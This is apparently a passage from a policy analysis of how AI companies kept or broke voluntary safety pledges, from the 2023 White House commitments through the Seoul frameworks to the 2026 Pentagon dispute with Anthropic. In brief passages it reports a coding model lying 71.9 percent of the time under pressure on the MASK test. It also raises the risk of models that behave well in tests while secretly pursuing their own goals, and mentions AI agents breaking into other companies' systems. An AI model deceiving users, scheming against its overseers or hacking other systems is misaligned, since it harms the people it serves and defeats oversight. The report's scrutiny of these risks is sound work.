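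The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues searched for documents on what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that a company adopted that March, before anyone had signed, counted as much as one it adopted because of the pledge. They recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show what they had done differently because they signed.

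Their evidence also stops less than three weeks before Trump took office, so it covers the pledge only under the government that had asked for it. During those 18 months, companies earned an average of about half the points under a sympathetic administration with a stated plan to regulate, so any later decline would start from a low level.

### Why the first companies to sign scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 24 points higher than those that signed in September. If they scored higher because the White House pressed the leading labs harder, their compliance should have fallen when that pressure ended in 2025. The change of president should have made little difference if the first companies to sign were simply those already doing what the commitments described.

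Wang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, that the promises better suited the first group's existing practices, because both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the week of the 2023 announcement, had also said that the companies may already have been following most of the guidelines, which officials had drawn up in consultation with technology leaders. The September group also included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell other kinds of software and had less to report about protecting advanced models.

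There are also some signs of pressure. In May 2023 Biden and his vice president, Kamala Harris, called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to impress on them their responsibility for safe AI. Those four companies later got the four highest scores. In July 2023 they promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices, and that same month they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that does this. This may be the clearest case of companies doing something new because of the pledge, though they might have done it anyway. Companies don't usually create an industry body in days, so they had probably been planning it while they negotiated with the White House.

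Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, leaving the company with few new models to report on and little reputation to protect. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 and averaged 74.4 percent, so the effect of signing early cannot be separated from the effect of being a large, active developer of advanced AI.

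Selection probably explains most of the gap. The White House first chose the leading developers, which already had research teams, published papers and business customers who wanted documentation. Pressure may still have produced some results, such as the agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Those agreements depended on a government body that wanted to test models, so they were more vulnerable to a change of government than the reports companies published for their customers.

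### What the repeal left standing

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That ended the duty to report safety tests but did not affect the companies' promises, which were never part of the order. The companies had intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, so they should have lasted longer now that federal regulation was further away. But a company that ignored them no longer had to worry that the White House would use its conduct as an argument for a law.

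In early March, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, then said that Anthropic still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

The deletion came six weeks after the change of government. It broke none of the eight promises, since no company had promised to keep the list on display, but it made the pledge easier to forget. Anthropic may have been tidying its website or may not have wanted to advertise an agreement with the previous president. The seventh promise, on bias and discrimination, was the most awkward to advertise. Trump had signed an order in January calling for AI free of "engineered social agendas", and in July he told federal agencies to buy only language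 models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. A company could still study discrimination and sell to the government, but it had less to gain from publicising the work. In the cost model, K rose slightly for that promise and the penalty for neglecting it fell.

The watchdog's notice prompted Clark, an Anthropic founder, to reaffirm the pledge in public, so critics can quote him if the company later breaks it. But the statement required almost nothing of Anthropic, so the episode is poor evidence that the same people could make the company accept a large sacrifice.

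Anthropic's current account of its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, suggests that much of the promised conduct has continued. Anthropic describes testing by outside experts, rewards for people who find flaws, controls on access to its models and detailed reports with each new model family. It still works with the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so at least one arrangement that depended on government interest has outlasted the Biden administration.

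The company lists the pledges related to each practice. It cites the 2024 Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a separate 2024 White House pledge against sexual abuse images, but not the 2023 commitments. The company may therefore be continuing these practices even though the 2023 pledge is no longer a reason for them. Under any president, customers want the reports and the company wants to protect its models from theft.

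Laws have also begun to cover some of what the companies pledged, though not the federal laws that Biden's officials had in mind. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for California's 2025 law on frontier AI and for other regulation, and it says it is preparing to meet legal deadlines on watermarking. The 2023 clause doesn't specify whether a state or foreign law can end a promise made to the White House, or whether a law on one subject releases a company from the other seven promises. A company could reasonably argue that parts of the pledge have already expired, and nobody has the authority to rule on this.

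### What the Trump administration has asked of the labs

The Trump administration did not adopt the 2023 list, but by 2026 it was asking companies to make other voluntary commitments. Some were modest, such as a pledge to support AI education for young people, under which Anthropic is paying for cybersecurity lessons in schools. The larger ones concerned national security, and two of them overlapped with Biden's list.

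| Request | What labs agree to do | What the public can check | Formal power to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's commitments, 2023 | Keep eight promises on testing, security, reporting and research | The full text, and whatever each company publishes | None |
| Review before release, June to August 2026 | Give the government certain models up to 30 days before release | Very little, because the framework is unpublished | None |
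| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee | The text, and whatever companies and auditors publish | None announced |

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to the details at the White House in early August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described the framework using accounts from people familiar with it. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk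 to national security, but a source told her that officials had not defined either phrase. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

The request is more demanding than most of what Biden asked for in 2023, when a company could satisfy much of the list by publishing documents it would have written anyway. A month is a long time for a lab to hold back a finished model when a rival may release a better one in the meantime. During the review, the government would keep the model in a secure environment, and the company's own employees would have only limited access to it.

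The public, however, can't tell whether any lab has done so. The administration decided not to publish the framework and still had not released it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants binding federal rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the technology companies know what is in it. Outsiders don't know which models count or what a lab agreed to, so they can't accuse it of breaking its word, and d is close to zero for everyone except the government.

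The government can still hurt a lab that refuses, even without formal power to penalise it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The companies had seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A lab that sells to federal agencies may hesitate to turn down a request from the same administration, even one it can legally refuse. If that is why labs take part, the review depends on the government alone, and a future president who lost interest could end it without the public noticing.

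The September agreement was more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

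Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be the federal agency most likely to act if a company misled customers about its safety promises.

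The new agreement has already had some effect. OpenAI linked its November programme for outside assessors to a White House accord, although Altman had made a broader promise earlier. The timing of the agreement suggests that the government returned to the subject because of new dangers. The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and public calls by the labs to slow development. There is no sign that officials were trying to hold anyone to the promises of 2023.

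Of the eight promises made under Biden, only those on testing and security therefore have a clear successor in Washington. A government worried about hackers and weapons would want these whichever party ran it. The promise to study discrimination has no equivalent in either of the 2026 security agreements. This fits a change in who was watching the companies better than a loss of attention, because the new administration followed AI companies closely but wanted different things from them.

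A threat of regulation backed the requests in 2023, but it is less clear whether one backs the new requests. Duball described the agreement as a stopgap and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the agreement legally binding. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the agreement was only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation. If the government makes the agreement binding, the clause from 2023 would apply for the first time, and companies could treat their old promises on testing as superseded. The promises on bias, privacy and watermarking would formally remain in effect, although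 the White House would not be asking about them.

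## The 2024 Seoul commitments and what followed a missed deadline

The White House promises had no dates, so a company could put off most of them without clearly breaking its word. Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. When the deadline came, anyone could check a company's website for the document, so if the companies that missed it faced no consequences, secrecy can't be the reason.

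### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. Each company agreed to decide in advance how much risk of severe harm it would tolerate from a model and to explain how it would stay below that threshold. It committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk low enough. The companies also promised to assess their models before release and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment.

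They also reaffirmed eight practices that closely match the White House list, so by the time Biden left office, the leading American labs had made much the same promises to two other governments.

The Seoul commitments left companies some room for excuses. A company could change its approach if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold sensitive commercial information. The commitments covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that none of its models required a framework.

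01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government added new names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Who met the deadline

The best-known counts came from outside government. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes what each signatory has published, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies as they stood in December 2025.

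| Record | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published around the deadline or earlier | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by the deadline, full version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

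The deadline seems to have had some effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, and that timing is hard to explain without the summit. But writing a framework takes a large company little effort, and few of the companies that missed the deadline published one afterwards. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had at least indicated that it was working on a plan for extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

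The Midas Project (2025) judged the frameworks' contents as well as their existence, and was harsher. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarised the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies had complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

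METR's comparison also shows gaps in the published frameworks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had set no conditions for halting a model's development, although the Seoul text calls for them. Other companies added escape clauses. Meta limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

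By July 2026, companies had retreated from even the stronger frameworks. A panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Nobody has the authority to decide whether such changes break the Seoul commitments. The companies could argue that the text allows approaches to evolve, although critics could reply that this doesn't release a company from its promise not to build a model it can't make safe.

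### xAI's late framework

Elon Musk's company xAI met the February deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said it would publish an update within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed that deadline, and reporters covered the story. xAI published the full version in August, six months after the draft.

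The complaints may have led xAI to finish its framework sooner, but the company also had another reason to finish it. Three weeks earlier it had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires such a framework. The delay did not stop the Pentagon from awarding xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July.

The August framework set one clear limit meant to guard against losing control of a model. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to mislead. In one example, the tester tells the model to promote the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

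Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the one-person watchdog AI Lab Watch, thought this was a very poor safeguard. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he argued that MASK measures whether a model will mislead people when told to, while the greater danger is a model that behaves well in tests but secretly pursues its own goals. He also thought a limit of 50 percent was far too high, even for a test that measured the right thing.

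xAI exceeded it within about a week. Its new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK, and the company released it anyway. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on a computer by itself than with one that only chats. Stein-Perlman noticed the breach, and The Information reported it at the end of September, quoting his complaint that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

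Customers don't appear to have minded. Grok Code Fast 1 rose to the top of the usage rankings that September at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, helped by a period of free access. Developers choosing a coding assistant want speed and a low price, and have little reason to check its maker's honesty threshold.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking had a dishonesty rate of 49 percent, just within the limit. xAI may have worked to meet the limit, or it may have been lucky. Stein-Perlman had also found that Grok 4 would still answer a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent, a week after xAI claimed to have safeguards in place. By the following week, the model refused. He could not tell whether his test had prompted the fix, but blocking one embarrassing answer is easier than withdrawing a popular product.

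At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new framework that it said complied with California's law on frontier AI. The framework kept the 50 percent limit in the same words, with no exception for coding models. The law makes such frameworks binding, so if xAI broke the limit again, it could face a fine of up to $1 million as well as a complaint from a watchdog. That fine would be small for a company that spends billions on computing.

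### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's lapse drew far more people into the argument. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, while presenting it as the best model on common tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on 9 April in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government's testing institute had examined the model. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the release was only "experimental", though by then all of Gemini's free users could use it.

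A short report appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

That might have been the end of it, but PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, kept going. In June it held what PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes as its biggest protest yet, outside the lab's London office. Its volunteers also wrote to their representatives, and on 29 August the group published PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) with the names of 63 parliamentarians. They asked Google to:

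- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests

The 63 signatories had less power than newspapers suggested by calling them British lawmakers. Only 14 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. Another 22, including two bishops, sat in the House of Lords, and 27 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They could embarrass Google, but they were far too few to pass a law.

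Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. The Seoul text requires companies to report what their models can do, but sets no deadline for doing so. It also requires them to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* therefore accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the assessment clause. Its case is stronger on the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved, because Google declined to do so when reporters asked.

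Google said it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that Gemini 2.5 had gone through "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute. Google gave TIME more detail, naming three of its outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitting that the British institute had received the model only after its release. The letter had therefore led Google to give an answer that reporters couldn't get in April, and that answer supported the critics' suspicion that the government had not tested the model in time to influence the launch.

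Google's conduct then improved for a while. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, it published safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes outside tests but does not identify most of the testers. The following month, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 3 in a post about its work with the British institute. The letter may have contributed to this improvement. However, Google had also signed the European code that summer, and California had passed its law in September, so Google's lawyers were by then asking for similar documents.

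The improvement didn't last. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's own framework requires a new assessment if an updated version performs materially better. Asked for that assessment, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the old one applied, and added that Google had run more tests, which it had not published. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on that model. Google supplied the definition both in this dispute, over whether an update counts as a new model, and in the 2025 dispute over whether an experimental release counts as a deployment.

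### What the lapses cost

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters nearby, in London. Google also had more to lose than Meta or xAI because it had a better reputation for safety. PauseAI did not choose its target on the basis of which company had behaved worst. Both factors make enforcement uneven, because a careful company near campaigners may suffer more than a careless one far away.

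OpenAI had lapses too. It published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's, but nobody organised a letter. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable at hacking. Its framework appeared to require that models with this rating have safeguards against acting on their own goals. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler did not find the wording ambiguous.

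| Lapse | Who raised it | Known cost | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories with no framework | METR, the Midas Project | Poor grades for some | Still had none in December 2025 |
| xAI's framework, six months late | The Midas Project, reporters | Bad publicity | Published it in August 2025 |
| xAI's coding model over the honesty limit | AI Lab Watch, The Information | Bad publicity | Kept the model on sale, and a later one came in just under the limit |
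| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Fortune, PauseAI, 63 parliamentarians | A protest and months of criticism | Published results with its next major model |
| Google's Deep Think update | The Midas Project | None known | Relied on its earlier assessment |
| OpenAI's Deep Research report | Reporters | None known | Published same-day reports for GPT-5 and some other models |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | The Midas Project, Mowshowitz, Adler | None known | Disputed the breach |

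Somebody noticed in every case, usually within weeks, but no company is known to have lost a customer, a contract or an important employee as a result. In the cost model, d was high, but the people who responded could impose almost no C. The companies corrected what was easy to correct, such as the date of a report, and kept selling the products.

### From Seoul to Paris to New Delhi

The host governments could have imposed heavier consequences, but they had shown little willingness to do so even at the start. The countries at Seoul did resolve in May 2024 to support further reports on the dangers of AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let Britain's testing institute examine their models before release, and Politico had reported that three had yet to do so. When a reporter for Computer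 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) asked whether Britain would make such promises mandatory, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Two months later Britain elected a new government. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had promised during the campaign to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 ministers had reportedly delayed their AI bill to stay closer to the Trump administration.

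The deadline fell in the same month, at France's AI Action Summit. France, unlike the Seoul hosts, used its meeting largely to promote investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. France had not asked for the frameworks, and a summit meant to attract AI companies was poorly suited to criticizing them.

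Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Many people took this as a signal to Washington that Britain had cooled on AI safety. The change mattered less for the Seoul pledge than it appeared to, because the institute kept testing models and still covered weapons and cyberattacks, the severe risks the companies had promised to address. The delay to the bill mattered more, because without it the institute could examine a model only when a company chose to hand it over, which Google had done late.

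India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and much of it was about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Companies made new voluntary commitments there on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These were reasonable things for India to want, but they didn't address what was left undone after Seoul. Companies kept attending the summits, but the people asking them for promises had changed and wanted different ones.

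### The watchdogs

That left the job to a few small organisations. The Midas Project, a nonprofit with a handful of staff led by Tyler Johnston, published its tracker of the Seoul promises when they fell due and now follows changes to the labs' policies on a public dashboard. METR has more money and expertise, but it also works with the labs. It lists the missing frameworks in its index without criticising anyone, and offers to help companies write them.

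The Future of Life Institute is far richer than the others, thanks mainly to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators for its index. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and noted that five of the nine had answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, and all of them except Alibaba received failing grades. Grades seem to matter most to companies that already care what safety researchers think.

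The institute that grades the companies has long campaigned for strict limits on AI, and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of them. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers add their own safeguards. That is a fair argument about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral signed a promise to publish a framework and had not published one by the end of 2025.

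Legal disputes can also easily burden a small watchdog. In 2025 Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop its conversion into a more conventional business. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was the Midas Project, which had campaigned for more openness about the conversion but had no part in the lawsuit. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the conversion. He later said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of the dispute.

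Another subpoena went to Encode, a group that had supported California's AI law. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former employees.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. It had some reason to ask, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI didn't need a record of conversations with journalists to learn about funding, and sources who fear that OpenAI will read their messages may stop talking to watchdogs. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

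The Midas Project kept publishing, and by 2026 it was criticising OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for new lapses. But a few such groups and a few reporters exposed most of the lapses since Seoul. If two or three of them ran out of money or had to spend a year answering lawyers, fewer people would check whether the companies follow the frameworks they published.

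## The 2026 Pentagon dispute: government, staff and users on different sides

In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. Hundreds of employees at rival labs and many ordinary users wanted Anthropic to keep the limits, so the dispute shows what happens when a lab's audiences want opposite things. When watchdogs complained about missing safety frameworks, no powerful opponent was pressing the labs to break their word.

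### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had worked with the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first leading lab to put its models on classified networks, where the military used Claude, its AI model, for intelligence analysis and planning. But it ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

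The company's chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that only required the Pentagon to obey the law would therefore have allowed much of what he feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually become critical to national defence and had offered to help with the research, so he could one day drop this limit without changing his principles.

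In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Officials denied wanting either use that Anthropic had ruled out. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and pointed out that it was illegal, DW reported. The officials' main complaint was that a private company would be deciding how the government could use AI, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

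Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations, later raised a practical concern, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident made him wonder whether Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

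The dispute was mostly over who would decide about future uses of Claude. A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier who might object during a mission, but Anthropic had set its two limits in advance, so officials could plan around them. Amodei also said that, as far as he knew, the limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon had sent new wording overnight, but a company spokesperson dismissed it as a compromise paired with "legalese" that would let the military ignore the safeguards at will (Fortune, 2026).

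### The penalty for refusing

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label exists to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited any legal authority. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose in his post and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" (reproduced in Nguyen, 2026, *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

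Hegseth also implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. That would have cost the company far more than its government contracts, since many large firms sell something to the Pentagon. Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought he could only be trying to destroy the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

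The government still needed Claude. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and Duffy noted that Anthropic's tools helped them do it. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the tools, and Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost in the meantime.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation as unconstitutional, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

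The judges disagreed about what the government was punishing. Rita Lin, the judge in California, saw retaliation against a critic and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. On that reading, K (the penalty for keeping a pledge) applied directly to Anthropic's two limits. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk even if its motives are good. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or chance being labeled a risk.

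Other parts of the government sided with Anthropic. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds defence, called the limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). But as a senator in the minority, he could only object to the actions of Hegseth, who could cancel contracts. In September Michael confirmed that the supply chain risk label still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

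### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On the day Anthropic refused, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They believed the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which would work only while neither knew the other's position.

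This plan was sensible because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic without losing much if it could buy a similar model elsewhere, but it would have struggled to blacklist all the leading labs at once. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but officials did not see its model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude, so the plan depended on OpenAI and Google.

Counts from four sources show that support grew quickly (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*; Silberling, 2026, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*; *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026; Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

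| Date | Google | OpenAI | Both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, early evening in California | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 | Axios |
| 27 February, before the Pentagon's deadline | More than 300 | More than 60 | More than 360 | Silberling |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March | No separate count | No separate count | Nearly 900 | Nolan |

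The 93 OpenAI employees who signed the open letter were about 1 percent of the company's staff, and the 573 at Google were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's. A coalition of unions and other workers' groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Many of these people were helping a competitor at some risk to their own careers. But unlike the OpenAI staff who backed Altman in 2023, the open letter's signers had not jointly threatened to resign if their leaders ignored their appeal.

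### OpenAI's contract

Altman seemed at first to side with the signers. On the evening of Thursday 26 February he told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company had long opposed the use of AI for "mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons". He called these limits, along with keeping humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions, "our main red lines". He also wrote that he would look for a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks.

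OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks had collapsed. The deal allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected. The employees had feared that the government would play one company against another, and this happened about a day after their letter appeared.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI insisted that its limits remained in place. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate its own filters, and that employees with security clearances would help oversee the work. The contract also named laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and weapons. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that this was safer than Anthropic's approach. She said Anthropic had supplied the military with models that lacked some of the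 usual safeguards, and so relied on written rules about their use (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

Mulligan had a point, since a filter can block a request that a written rule can only forbid. But OpenAI's filters protect people only if the company can keep adjusting them, and Michael had cited that same ability as a reason to exclude Anthropic. If a filter blocks something the Pentagon badly wants, the Pentagon may exclude OpenAI too.

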